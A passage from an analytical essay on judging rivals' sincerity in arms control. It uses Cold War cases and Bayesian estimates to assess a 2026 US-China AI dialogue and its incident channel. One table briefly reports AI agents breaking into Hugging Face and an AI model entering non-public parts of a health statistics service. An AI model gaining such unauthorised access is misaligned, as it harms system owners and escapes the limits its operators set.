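The CIA also consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons. He doubted the agencies' sources, who were mostly passing on second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. His doubts grew because an American professor living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. But nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip southeast of the compound, so someone elsewhere in a large city could easily have missed an accident.

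In 1986 Soviet officials briefed Meselson in Moscow and diplomats in Geneva, at a review of the convention. An American scientist's note in the National Library of Medicine links these briefings to the approaching review and to a new Soviet willingness, after Chernobyl, to discuss disasters. That willingness was real, but here officials used it to support a false story. Meselson told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence favoured the Soviet account, but the government under suspicion had selected much of that evidence.

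He changed his mind when he could collect his own evidence. In 1992 and 1993 his team interviewed families, examined autopsy slides and compared the victims' locations with wind records. The team estimated that the release was between a few milligrams and a gram, which might have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons experts disagreed and thought it must have involved pounds. The Defense Intelligence Agency considered peaceful and military research on disease "virtually indistinguishable", so even a visitor to the laboratory might have struggled to tell whether its work was permitted.

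Washington had also damaged its credibility in the 1980s by accusing Soviet allies of using a fungal poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Investigators eventually found the charge unsubstantiated. Meselson had helped investigate it, so he had reason to be cautious when the same agencies blamed Moscow for the anthrax.

| Indicator | What outsiders could see | Did it point the right way? |
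|---|---|---|
| Costly commitments | Moscow signed a ban that nobody could check | Neither way, since signing was cheap |
| Inspection and data sharing | Moscow kept investigators out of Sverdlovsk, then offered selected medical data | The refusal did, weakly, because the city was off-limits to all foreigners. The data pointed the wrong way |
| Consistency at home and abroad | Officials usually announced epidemics but said nothing about this one until foreigners asked | Yes, but only after the accident |
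| Continuity through crises | Moscow stayed in the convention throughout the dispute | Neither way, since staying was cheap too |

American analysts had long suspected the compound but had no strong case until the filter failed. The accusations did not end the programme. Yeltsin said that KGB head Yuri Andropov had the Sverdlovsk facilities scrapped, but that officials moved the work elsewhere. Wampler and Blanton write that a replacement plant in Kazakhstan could make an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days.

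### Gorbachev's change of course

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. Over the next four years he accepted limits on nuclear and conventional forces and mostly carried them out, so he was sincere about them. American intelligence agencies were slow to recognise this. The right-hand column of the table summarises Yarhi-Milo's account of their National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgements they wrote for the president.

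| Year | What Moscow did | What American estimates concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Stopped nuclear tests and asked Washington to do the same | Moscow wanted arms control to protect its own forces and limit American modernisation |
| 1986 | Admitted American seismic monitors to its test site and accepted inspection of military exercises | Gorbachev mainly feared the American missile defence programme, and his proposals were propaganda |
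| 1987 | Signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | His initiatives were tactical and served traditional Soviet goals |
| 1988 | Began to leave Afghanistan, proposed competitive elections and announced large troop cuts | Soviet goals had not significantly changed |
| 1989 | Began the troop cuts | Analysts revised their view in mid-1989, but still warned of a possible unprovoked attack five days after the Berlin Wall fell |

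The early steps deserved some suspicion. Gorbachev could restart nuclear tests at any time, and did in 1987. The monitors were a private project between the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov and an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council. Hoffman (2010) reports in *The Glasnost tours* that the Soviet military strongly opposed them and won a promise that the Americans would switch them off if testing resumed. The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the project and told its propaganda department to exploit it.

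Still, Ronald Reagan had refused to join the test ban because he doubted that anyone could verify it. Once the monitors began to make verification easier, his continued refusal was mild evidence against Washington's sincerity.

Moscow accepted more demanding inspections that September. Under an agreement that 35 states reached in Stockholm, a government that doubted another's account of its military exercises could send inspectors within 36 hours. The host could not refuse, though it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year.

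The INF Treaty of December 1987 went much further, banning all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Inspectors checked the declared stocks, watched the destruction and could visit listed sites at short notice for 13 years. They also kept a permanent watch at the gates of one missile plant in each country. If the Soviet Union had been insincere, it would still have given up more than twice as many missiles as the United States and much of its chance to hide replacements. An American paper in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, had judged that Soviet planners saw almost no chance of arms control eliminating a whole class of weapons, which the treaty then did.

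In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks, and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, without asking for anything in return. American analysts kept their estimate of Soviet strength unchanged until late 1989, when the cuts were under way. Waiting was reasonable for estimating military strength, but the announcement was already evidence about Soviet intentions, because breaking such a public promise would have embarrassed Gorbachev internationally.

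#### Why the estimates hardly moved

The analysts plausibly explained each concession by the Soviet Union's economic trouble, which meant Gorbachev needed lower military spending and a less threatening United States. They were largely right, but this did not show that he was insincere, because a leader can sincerely accept mutual limits when his reason is that he cannot afford a race. The analysts needed to ask whether he would return to the race once the economy recovered, and how much of his arsenal he would have destroyed by then.

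Suppose an analyst in early 1987 saw a 10% chance that Gorbachev was sincerely willing to accept mutual limits. If a sincere leader was six times as likely as an insincere one to accept the INF inspections, the treaty should have raised that estimate to 40%. If, given the earlier steps, a sincere leader was also twice as likely to withdraw from Afghanistan and three times as likely to cut troops, the estimate should then have risen to 57% and 80%. A sceptic who thought economic trouble might force an insincere leader to do the same could have used ratios of 2, 1.5 and 1.5, and would still have moved from 10% to 33%. Analysts whose estimate did not change were in effect assuming that an insincere leader was just as likely as a sincere one to open his missile bases to inspection.

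| Indicator | What outsiders could see | Did it point the right way? |
|---|---|---|
| Costly commitments | Unequal missile cuts, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and troop cuts | Yes, strongly from late 1987 |
| Inspection and data sharing | Foreign inspectors at exercises and missile sites | Yes for those forces, but not for biological weapons |
| Consistency at home and abroad | Political reforms matched the new foreign policy, but officials denied a treaty violation | Mostly, from mid-1988 |
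| Continuity through crises | Talks continued after the Reykjavik summit failed in October 1986 | Yes |

The Reykjavik summit collapsed because Gorbachev insisted on limits to Reagan's missile defence programme. Four months later he offered to negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately. He gave up a demand so that the talks could continue, which was better evidence of his intentions than attending the next meeting would have been.

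The Soviet biological weapons programme continued throughout these years, so an observer who inferred from the INF inspections that Moscow was complying with its other treaties would have been wrong. Similarly, a government could honestly accept a cap on AI training runs while breaking a separate promise about military uses.

#### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles, allowed large early-warning radars only on a country's borders and facing outward, so that they would be less useful for directing a nationwide defence. In 1983 an American satellite photographed one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory (Los Angeles Times, *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation*, 1989). Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space.

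Press reports in the CIA's files, such as *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, treated the radar's location as a sign that Moscow was preparing a nationwide missile defence. The CIA's own analysts had a better explanation. According to Hoffman, they concluded in June 1986 that the radar would close a gap in early warning, and that the builders had chosen the site because it was cheaper and close to transport. The radar violated the ABM Treaty, but it was weak evidence that Moscow planned to escape the treaty altogether.

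Soviet officials knew that the radar violated the treaty. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on arms control for the Central Committee, said so in an internal paper in December 1986. Velikhov took American congressmen to see the radar in September 1987, and nobody stopped them from taking more than 1,000 photographs. But Gorbachev then offered only to pause construction. That November, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze and five other senior officials signed a memo that proposed trading the radar for American concessions. The National Security Archive published the memo as *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*.

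In August 1988 Moscow again refused to dismantle the station, and soon handed it to the Soviet Academy of Sciences. An ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute had become a matter of "face" (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*). American officials had considered letting Moscow save some of its investment by building a space facility on the site, according to the U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*. In September 1989 Gorbachev promised to remove the radar without conditions, and workers began to take it down in May 1990 (Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*).

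When Shevardnadze admitted the violation in October 1989, he said the leadership had taken some time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the memo almost two years earlier.

A new leader who inherits a violation may leave it in place because his generals object, because the site cost a lot of money or because he wants something in return. Suppose that 60% of sincere leaders and 90% of insincere ones would still be defending an inherited violation after two years. Seeing a leader do so would then lower a 40% estimate of his sincerity to 31% (a likelihood ratio of 0.67). Starting a new violation would be much stronger evidence of insincerity. In the Soviet case, the radar should have slowed the rise in an observer's estimate of sincerity after the INF Treaty, but not cancelled it.

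The treaty also restricted American radars abroad, and Moscow complained when Washington began replacing those at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain with powerful new ones. Washington called this permitted modernisation. The new radars were evidence that it, too, interpreted the treaty in its own favour, although it never hid their purpose.

A state that refuses an inspection may be hiding weakness, as Moscow was in the same years and Britain had been between the wars. The Pentagon claimed that lasers at Sary Shagan, a secret Soviet site, could attack satellites. Velikhov proposed showing the Americans that this was false, but the Central Committee refused in February 1987 after its staff warned that visitors would see how old the equipment was. When Americans visited in 1989, the physicist Frank von Hippel called the laser installation "sort of a relic".

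### Détente and its limits

The 1970s are harder to judge because Moscow accepted some limits and ignored others. It signed the ABM Treaty and a freeze on missile launchers in 1972. In June 1979 it signed SALT II, which called for each side to cut its strategic missiles and bombers to 2,250. But it also intervened in 26 conflicts from 1975 to 1980, according to a count Yarhi-Milo cites. Its involvement was low-level in 11 and covert or semi-military in 13, but it used force directly in Ethiopia and Afghanistan.

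Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, had also signed a set of principles in 1972 promising that neither country would seek advantage at the other's expense. The principles did not define what would count as a breach. Americans could take them to rule out Soviet intervention in Africa, but Brezhnev told a party congress in 1976 that détente did not end the struggle between classes. His speech to his own party was a more accurate guide to Soviet policy than the principles were.

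| Indicator | What outsiders could see | Did it point the right way? |
|---|---|---|
| Costly commitments | Moscow accepted numerical limits but modernised its missiles within them | Yes for the limits themselves, but they revealed little about wider aims |
| Inspection and data sharing | Moscow relied on satellite checks, refused inspectors and for SALT II supplied figures on its own forces | Yes, as modest evidence of narrow cooperation |
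| Consistency at home and abroad | Brezhnev told his party that the wider struggle would continue | Yes |
| Continuity through crises | Arms talks survived wars in Africa until the invasion of Afghanistan | Neither way on wider restraint |

The Senate never approved SALT II, but both governments broadly kept to its main limits until 1986. An observer in 1979 should therefore have expected Moscow to accept a cap on missile launchers but not to stop expanding its influence by force. Much of the American argument about détente came from treating these two questions as one.

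The argument divided Jimmy Carter's advisers. By early 1979 Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, was convinced that the interventions were part of a grand design. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance thought Moscow was taking opportunities as they came. Carter wavered until the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Vance still regarded the invasion as an aberration with mainly defensive motives.

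A false alarm in 1979 made the debate worse. American officials discovered a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba, and Brzezinski took it as a sign of expansion. The brigade had been there since 1962, so finding it gave officials no new evidence about Soviet intentions.

### Team B

In 1976, during détente, the American government tried to improve its intelligence estimates by inviting outsiders to challenge them. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of private citizens, believed that the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet progress in strategic weapons. CIA director William Colby had deflected the board's first proposal for a competing analysis, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to one. Three outside groups, known together as Team B, examined the same intelligence as the government's analysts, with two studying technical questions and one studying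 Soviet objectives.

Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the group on objectives. According to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Paul Wolfowitz and General Daniel Graham were among those who attended in August, and Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze. All were known for taking a hard line on Moscow. The group's report, dated 1 December 1976, accused the agencies of underestimating Soviet ambitions.

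The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) approved of using outside critics and found the technical groups constructive. It did not try to decide who was right about the Soviet Union, but it concluded that the objectives group's membership had predetermined the outcome. That group also spent much of its effort on old estimates instead of writing an alternative to the current one. The agencies made matters worse by sending fairly junior analysts to debate famous opponents, and someone leaked a one-sided account of the dispute to the press.

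Senator Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise little more than camouflage for an attempt to force a bleaker estimate. He pointed out that the normal process already allowed dissent and that the Defense Department had more people working on the 1976 estimate than the CIA or the State Department did.

Some of Team B's specific claims can now be checked, and they have held up poorly. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. It also found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a new way of detecting submarines without sound, yet suggested that Moscow might have secretly deployed one. That was possible, but the group was treating a lack of evidence as a reason to worry.

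Team B's broader complaint, that analysts put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives, was better supported. An internal comment in the CIA's files, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, agreed with it, though it called the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic". Team B still has defenders. The introduction to its report in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that some of the faults Team B found persist, such as the habit of looking at each weapons programme in isolation.

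The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recommended that outside panels include a wide range of views. A government judging a rival's AI cooperation could appoint one group to make the best case that the rival is sincere and another to make the best case that it is not. The two groups should have equally senior members and make forecasts that someone will later check.

### What leaders and analysts paid attention to

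Keren Yarhi-Milo studied which evidence people use to judge an adversary's intentions. She examined more than 30,000 archival documents and interviewed former officials about three periods: the Carter administration, Reagan's second term, and Britain's dealings with Nazi Germany in the 1930s. For each period, she checked whether opinions changed when particular evidence appeared and whether people cited that evidence as their reason. She also compared political leaders with intelligence agencies. She did not try to establish who was right, but we can often judge that from the later record.

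Leaders judging an adversary's intentions seldom cited the size of its forces. They relied on personal impressions and on its behaviour, which they interpreted in light of their earlier beliefs. Reagan met Gorbachev at four summits and came to regard him almost as a friend. He was also impressed when people on lists he had privately given Gorbachev were allowed to leave the Soviet Union. Caspar Weinberger, his defence secretary until 1987, had much less contact with Soviet leaders and dismissed even the concessions that required real sacrifices. In 1990 he still did not accept that the INF Treaty and the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant Moscow had given up its aggressive aims.

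Reagan's impression was right, but Neville Chamberlain trusted his own impression of a rival with terrible results. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, the British prime minister wrote that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon", and he gave this impression more weight than Hitler's record of broken promises. Carter's impressions misled him too. He thought he had reached an understanding with Brezhnev in Vienna in June 1979, so the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan six months later felt like a personal betrayal.

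Judging a rival's intentions from face-to-face meetings requires particular caution, because leaders remember the meetings vividly and a skilled deceiver can use them as easily as an honest partner can. Trump and Xi's warmth in Shenzhen is therefore weak evidence of their intentions.

Intelligence agencies made a different mistake by inferring intentions largely from the weapons they had spent years counting. British military chiefs thought Germany was unlikely to risk war until its forces were ready, and in April 1938 they estimated that those forces would not be ready before January 1942. In both the 1970s and the 1980s, American agencies treated the growth of Soviet forces as the best guide to Soviet aims.

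Yarhi-Milo found that this reasoning was sometimes circular. Analysts assumed hostile intentions when they estimated how many weapons Moscow would build, then used the high estimate as evidence of hostile intentions. The agencies did overestimate Soviet strategic forces in the 1980s. An analyst studying a rival's AI programme could do the same by assuming that the rival is racing, concluding that it must have secret data centres, and citing those data centres as proof.

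Observers should choose their test of a rival's intentions in advance, and the test should give warning while there is still time to respond. Nevile Henderson, the British ambassador in Berlin, chose his in advance, but it gave warning too late. In July 1937 he wrote that he would doubt Germany's aggressive intentions towards Britain until it broke the 1935 Anglo-German naval agreement. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939, after he had occupied Prague and four months before the war began.

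### Whether anyone can know a rival's intentions

Sebastian Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, doubts that better methods of assessment would help much. He argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour reliably reveals its intentions, so great powers will normally compete. In the Belfer Center's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, he applies this argument to the two countries and warns that the resulting security dilemma could push them into an arms race.

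In his 2021 book, Rosato re-examines several supposed examples of rivals learning to trust each other, including the end of the Cold War. He finds that the states still mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. The Soviet record partly supports him. Gorbachev's government was hiding biological weapons while it was destroying missiles, and American agencies were still warning of an attack after he had begun to withdraw troops.

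*Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015) contains replies to Rosato from four scholars, whose earlier work gives several reasons to disagree with him. Andrew Kydd modelled how a state can reassure a rival by taking a risky first step. Charles Glaser argues that military policy carries information about motives, so a state can reassure others by accepting verified limits on offensive weapons. Mark Haas found that domestic change mattered in the Soviet case, since most American leaders believed in Gorbachev's liberal aims only once he proposed major democratic reforms. Greater tolerance alone had not convinced them. John Owen has argued that liberal states tend to trust governments they recognise as liberal, although this offers little help with Washington and Beijing.

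Part of the disagreement is about how much confidence a state needs. Rosato is right that no list of indicators will produce certainty, and intentions can change after an observer has read them correctly. But the sincere state in the game at the beginning needed only 50% or 87.5% confidence in its rival's restraint, depending on how much it feared being left behind. Evidence that raises its estimate from 40% to 80% would meet the lower threshold but not the higher one. Rosato's pessimism is therefore most convincing when a single mistake could be fatal, as it might be if advanced AI gave one state a decisive advantage.

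Reagan could sign the INF Treaty without being certain of Gorbachev's intentions, because inspectors could check the missiles and the United States kept thousands of other nuclear weapons. The two sides limited what each could lose if it had misjudged the other.

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The INF inspections are better evidence that rivals can accept intrusive inspections than that the same methods would work for AI. Missiles are large objects that leave a factory, sit in known places and stay destroyed once crushed or burned. An AI model is a file, so a government could delete it in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. Inspectors can count chips, but they can't learn from the count what the chips are doing.

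Biological weapons are a closer match to AI in this respect, since the same research can serve peaceful or military purposes and a cheat can move it to another site. But AI is easier to monitor, because training the most capable models still takes huge data centres, while a germ laboratory fits in an ordinary building. Companies also sell their models to the public, so foreigners can test them directly, which nobody outside the Soviet programme could do with its anthrax. These advantages would disappear if a government trained a model in a small or hidden facility and never released it.

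The difference in pace is more serious. American agencies took about four years to revise their view of Gorbachev, and Yeltsin's admission came 13 years after the Sverdlovsk accident. AI companies replace their leading models several times a year, so an assessment that slow could be correct but arrive long after the decision it was meant to inform.

Economic pressure also made Gorbachev unusually willing to make concessions. The United States and China are both investing heavily in AI and expect to profit from it, so even a sincere government might offer far less than he did. An observer who waits for concessions as large as his could mistake a sincere rival for an insincere one.

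The sample is also small. All three cases involve the same country, and outsiders know so much about them largely because it collapsed. States that deceived their rivals and survived may never have opened the relevant files, so we cannot tell from these cases how often careful observers miss a deception.

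## The US-China AI dialogue of 2026 assessed step by step

Outsiders needed years to judge Soviet intentions, and the US-China dialogue on AI is only a few months old. Its public record is thin, but an observer can already estimate rough probabilities that it builds trust or covers a race, and decide which future events should change those estimates.

### What the two governments agreed

At their meeting in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold the dialogue. China's Foreign Ministry announced the agreement on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry gave no timetable, and the US government had issued no similar statement when CSIS, a Washington research institute, published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*.

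Beijing then said less in public than Washington. By July the two governments were planning talks for September, but China's Foreign Ministry had not commented in public since May, Quartz (2026) reported. When a journalist asked on 7 September whether the talks would take place that month, ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Neither government's silence is useful evidence of whether it is sincere, because a sincere state might also avoid announcing a meeting that could still be cancelled.

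Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York on 20 September. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese blogger's account, says they talked for eight hours at JPMorgan's headquarters. They also had tariffs to discuss, so nobody outside the talks knows how much of that time went to AI. China's Commerce Ministry described the AI talks as the first held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The next day Bessent said on television that the two sides had agreed on a line for AI safety incidents and would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months (ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题*, 2026).

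The White House published the terms late on 25 September, after Xi's state visit, and Beijing published its own version the next day. The table compares the White House's terms, as reported in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with those in Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

| | Washington's version | Beijing's version |
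|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks and benefits of super intelligence (SI) | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI-related incidents |

The two versions are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. That makes the September agreement much firmer than the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which only Washington has described. But the governments agreed only to meet and to set up a channel, without saying when they would have to use it.

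On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. China's public summary did not list that topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). World Journal's *貝森特：別對美中AI監管抱持幻想* notes that Bessent did not promise any limits on AI development.

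Supporters of the dialogue don't expect such limits soon either. Xiao, the deputy director of CISS at Tsinghua, wants the dialogue to manage shared risks and keep competition from causing a crisis. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows, VOA reported. The dialogue could therefore achieve everything its supporters hope for without showing whether either government would accept a cap on training.

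### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear whether the two governments held the round reportedly set for 27 November. United Daily News reported that both had confirmed the date and that their teams had discussed the agenda and participants, but no other outlet seems to have reported the date independently. On 24 November, a photo caption in Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an article for the Chinese magazine Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of the round by early December.

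That silence is some evidence that it did not happen. China's Commerce Ministry published a summary of US-China farm trade talks the day after they ended on 24 November (Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*). Chinese state media reported the September AI talks just as quickly (China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

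Suppose the report of a confirmed date made the round 80% likely. Suppose also that the chance of public silence was 25% if the round took place and 90% if it did not. The silence then lowers the probability that the round took place to 53%, so an observer should not count it as either held or missed.

The governments may have postponed the round, held it quietly or treated the Shenzhen summit as the promised meeting. A postponement of a few weeks would mean little because another summit is due in Miami in December. If the year ends with no meeting held or scheduled, the dialogue will look more like the Geneva talks of 2024, which lapsed after one session.

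### What the incident channel still lacks

On 17 November, EconoTimes found no public statement of who would staff the channel, which incidents a government should report, or what either side should do after a warning. Two specialists quoted by VOA suggested possible triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The table applies both suggestions to three incidents from 2026.

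| Incident | Unauthorised access in either country? | Serious physical or economic harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the American AI platform Hugging Face | Yes | Probably not |
| An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service | No, because Australia is a third country | No known harm |
| A chatbot's false report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship | No | No, because an analyst intervened |

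The third incident came closest to a military clash, but neither trigger would cover it. According to Huxiu's retelling of a CNN report, an American military analyst used a chatbot to examine the ship's voyage during the conflict with Iran, and it wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment. CNN published the story two days before the New York talks, and the Huxiu blogger suggests a connection, but neither government has confirmed one.

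A threshold that covered near misses would have applied to this case. It would also have required the Pentagon to tell Beijing about an operation that never happened, which even a sincere government might refuse to do. A narrower rule could require a warning only when an AI error had led armed forces to move against the other country's ships, aircraft or territory, and let the sender leave out how it collected the intelligence.

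Staffing for the line is equally unsettled. Bessent leads for Washington, but when Huxiu published its account in late September, China had not clearly said who would answer on its side. A treasury secretary can negotiate a channel, but he is unlikely to be the right person to explain at short notice why an AI agent has attacked a power company. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then technical staff to handle the warnings. Without such a system, a government cannot promise prompt notice, because it may learn of an incident only through the press.

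The two sides must also decide how much to reveal. To help the other side defend itself, a warning must say what a model did, but explaining exactly how the model got in could teach that side to attack. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that without a shared understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack. The first message should therefore at least state whether the sender has lost control of a system and, if so, what the sender is doing to stop it.

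### Washington judging Beijing

The hypothesis is that in December 2026 the Chinese government would accept and comply with a verified cap on its largest training runs if the United States did the same. The starting probability is again 40%. The likelihood ratios in this section are the author's estimates. Each takes into account the evidence in the rows above it, so that the same decision in Beijing is not counted twice.

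| Evidence about Beijing | Likelihood ratio: best guess (range) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Costly commitments:** Chinese companies signed safety pledges but were slow to fulfil them, and no known Chinese rule delays the best models because of catastrophic risks | 0.9 (0.7 to 1.1) | Many sincere states would also wait for a mutual limit, and a state-backed laboratory has published tests for severe risks |
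| **Inspection and data sharing:** Beijing agreed to an incident channel but has not publicly offered access to models, chip records or data centres | 0.9 (0.8 to 1.0) | Washington is not known to have asked for such access, so this is weaker evidence than a refusal |
| **Home and abroad:** Xi tells both audiences that humans must control AI, but his Foreign Ministry rejected calls to slow down | 0.9 (0.75 to 1.1) | A country that is behind has an honest reason to reject a slowdown proposed by the leader's companies |
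| **Continuity:** Beijing kept talking after American accusations of copying and new chip controls | 1.2 (1.0 to 1.5) | Staying had a political price, but trade gave insincere states a reason to stay too |

In mid-September, after the heads of American AI companies had called for coordination on safety, China's Foreign Ministry warned people not to "spread panic", ifeng reported. This is the clearest Chinese statement against restraint in these months. But the ministry was responding to companies that were ahead, and a slowdown might have frozen their lead, so the statement is only weak evidence of how China would view an equal cap.

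On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, according to Huxiu. China responded to the charge and still attended the New York talks 12 days later.

Multiplying the four best-guess ratios gives 0.87, which lowers the estimate of Beijing's sincerity from 40% to 37%. Using the lowest ratio in every row gives 22%, and using the highest gives 55%. Both extremes are unlikely, because they require all four guesses to be wrong in the same direction.

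### Beijing judging Washington

A Chinese analyst would test the same hypothesis about the United States, starting from the same 40%.

| Evidence about Washington | Likelihood ratio: best guess (range) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Costly commitments:** No general rule delays the best American models, and a leading company weakened its promise to pause | 0.85 (0.65 to 1.05) | Sincere states also race until limits are mutual, and the company's decision was not the government's |
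| **Inspection and data sharing:** Bessent publicly proposed exchanging test methods and prompt warnings, but nothing more revealing | 1.05 (0.9 to 1.2) | The proposal is useful but cheap, and Washington has not yet carried it out |
| **Home and abroad:** Trump rejects regulation in front of both audiences but accepts undefined "minimal" guardrails | 0.6 (0.4 to 0.9) | Presidents who would never accept a limit are more likely to talk like this, though the talk also pleases voters and investors |
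| **Continuity:** Washington pursued the channel and planned a further round, but tightened chip controls days before the Shenzhen summit | 1.1 (0.8 to 1.4) | A sincere state may restrict a rival's chips while it races, and trade gave both governments a reason to keep talking |

Some American actions that look like restraint do not belong in the first row. World Journal reports that in June the government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable 5, and restored it some weeks later. The suspension may have cost Anthropic some sales, but it limited who could use the models, not what Anthropic could build. An insincere government would gladly accept that limit because it keeps the models from rivals.

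A Chinese analyst would also notice how often American officials link the talks to American superiority. In May Bessent said that the two countries could have wholesome discussions about AI because the United States was ahead, and he doubted the talks would be happening if China had such a lead. The Straits Times reported that after Shenzhen he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A leading country that sincerely wanted to cooperate could believe this and still accept a cap that kept both countries at their current levels. But Beijing would learn more about American intentions from an offer that also allowed China to catch up.

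The best guesses for the likelihood ratios multiply to 0.59, which lowers the estimated probability that the US is sincere from 40% to 28%. The lowest ratios give 11% and the highest 51%.

The gap between the two countries comes almost entirely from the row on public statements. Without that row, the estimates would be 39% for Beijing and 40% for Washington. Beijing controls official statements more tightly than Washington does, so the gap may reflect how the two governments talk more than what they would accept, which is a good reason not to conclude that Beijing is more sincere.

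### Which estimate matters most

The next table changes one estimate at a time across its range and leaves the others at their best guesses.

| Estimate changed | Beijing's sincerity | Washington's sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| Costly commitments | 31% to 42% | 23% to 33% |
| Inspection and data sharing | 34% to 39% | 25% to 31% |
| Home and abroad | 33% to 42% | 21% to 37% |
| Continuity | 33% to 42% | 22% to 33% |
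| Starting probability, from 20% to 60% | 18% to 57% | 13% to 47% |

The starting probability matters far more than any of the evidence. An American official who starts with a 20% probability that the other side is sincere ends at 18%, and a colleague who starts at 60% ends at 57%. Both may feel that events have confirmed their view, but they have learned very little, because most of what the governments did in 2026 is nearly as likely from an insincere state as from a sincere one.

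Of the four kinds of evidence, Trump's statements change the estimate for Washington the most. The effects on the estimate for Beijing differ less. Commitments change it slightly more than continuity does, and continuity changes it slightly more than public statements do.

Officials in either capital can improve on these figures because they know what they asked for in private, who answered and how long it took. If Washington asked in October for a list of reportable incidents and Beijing never replied, an American analyst should lower the figure in the second row of the first table. The analyst can't treat the missing list as a Chinese refusal unless Washington asked for it.

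In the opening game, the sincere state needed to be 50% confident of its rival's restraint before it would hold back. Both best guesses are below that threshold. On these estimates, neither government should stop its largest training runs in the hope that the other will follow. But a probability of 28% or 37% is too high to dismiss, and both governments have the means to find out more.

### Tests with the answers interpreted in advance

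A good test is a proposal that a sincere state can easily carry out but an insincere one would rather avoid. Before making the proposal, the observer should write down what each answer will mean. In the tests below, acceptance means agreeing within 30 days and carrying out the proposal within 90. Delay means agreeing in principle but missing either deadline. Refusal includes attaching a condition that the other side obviously cannot meet, such as ending all chip controls.

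#### A staffed channel with written thresholds

Each government would name an office, staff it at all hours and exchange a one-page list of incidents that require a warning. In writing the list, they could draw on unofficial talks held in Dubai in November 2025, where more than 30 people from the two countries discussed levels of AI risk, worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side means by "loss of control" (Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held*, 2025).

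Acceptance would mostly show that a government wants the channel to work, since even an insincere state fears accidents and would often agree. Refusal would be more revealing because the request is modest. Delay might only mean that officials disagree. Differing views inside the American administration have slowed a memorandum on preventing accidents that the two militaries are already negotiating, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

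#### An unannounced drill

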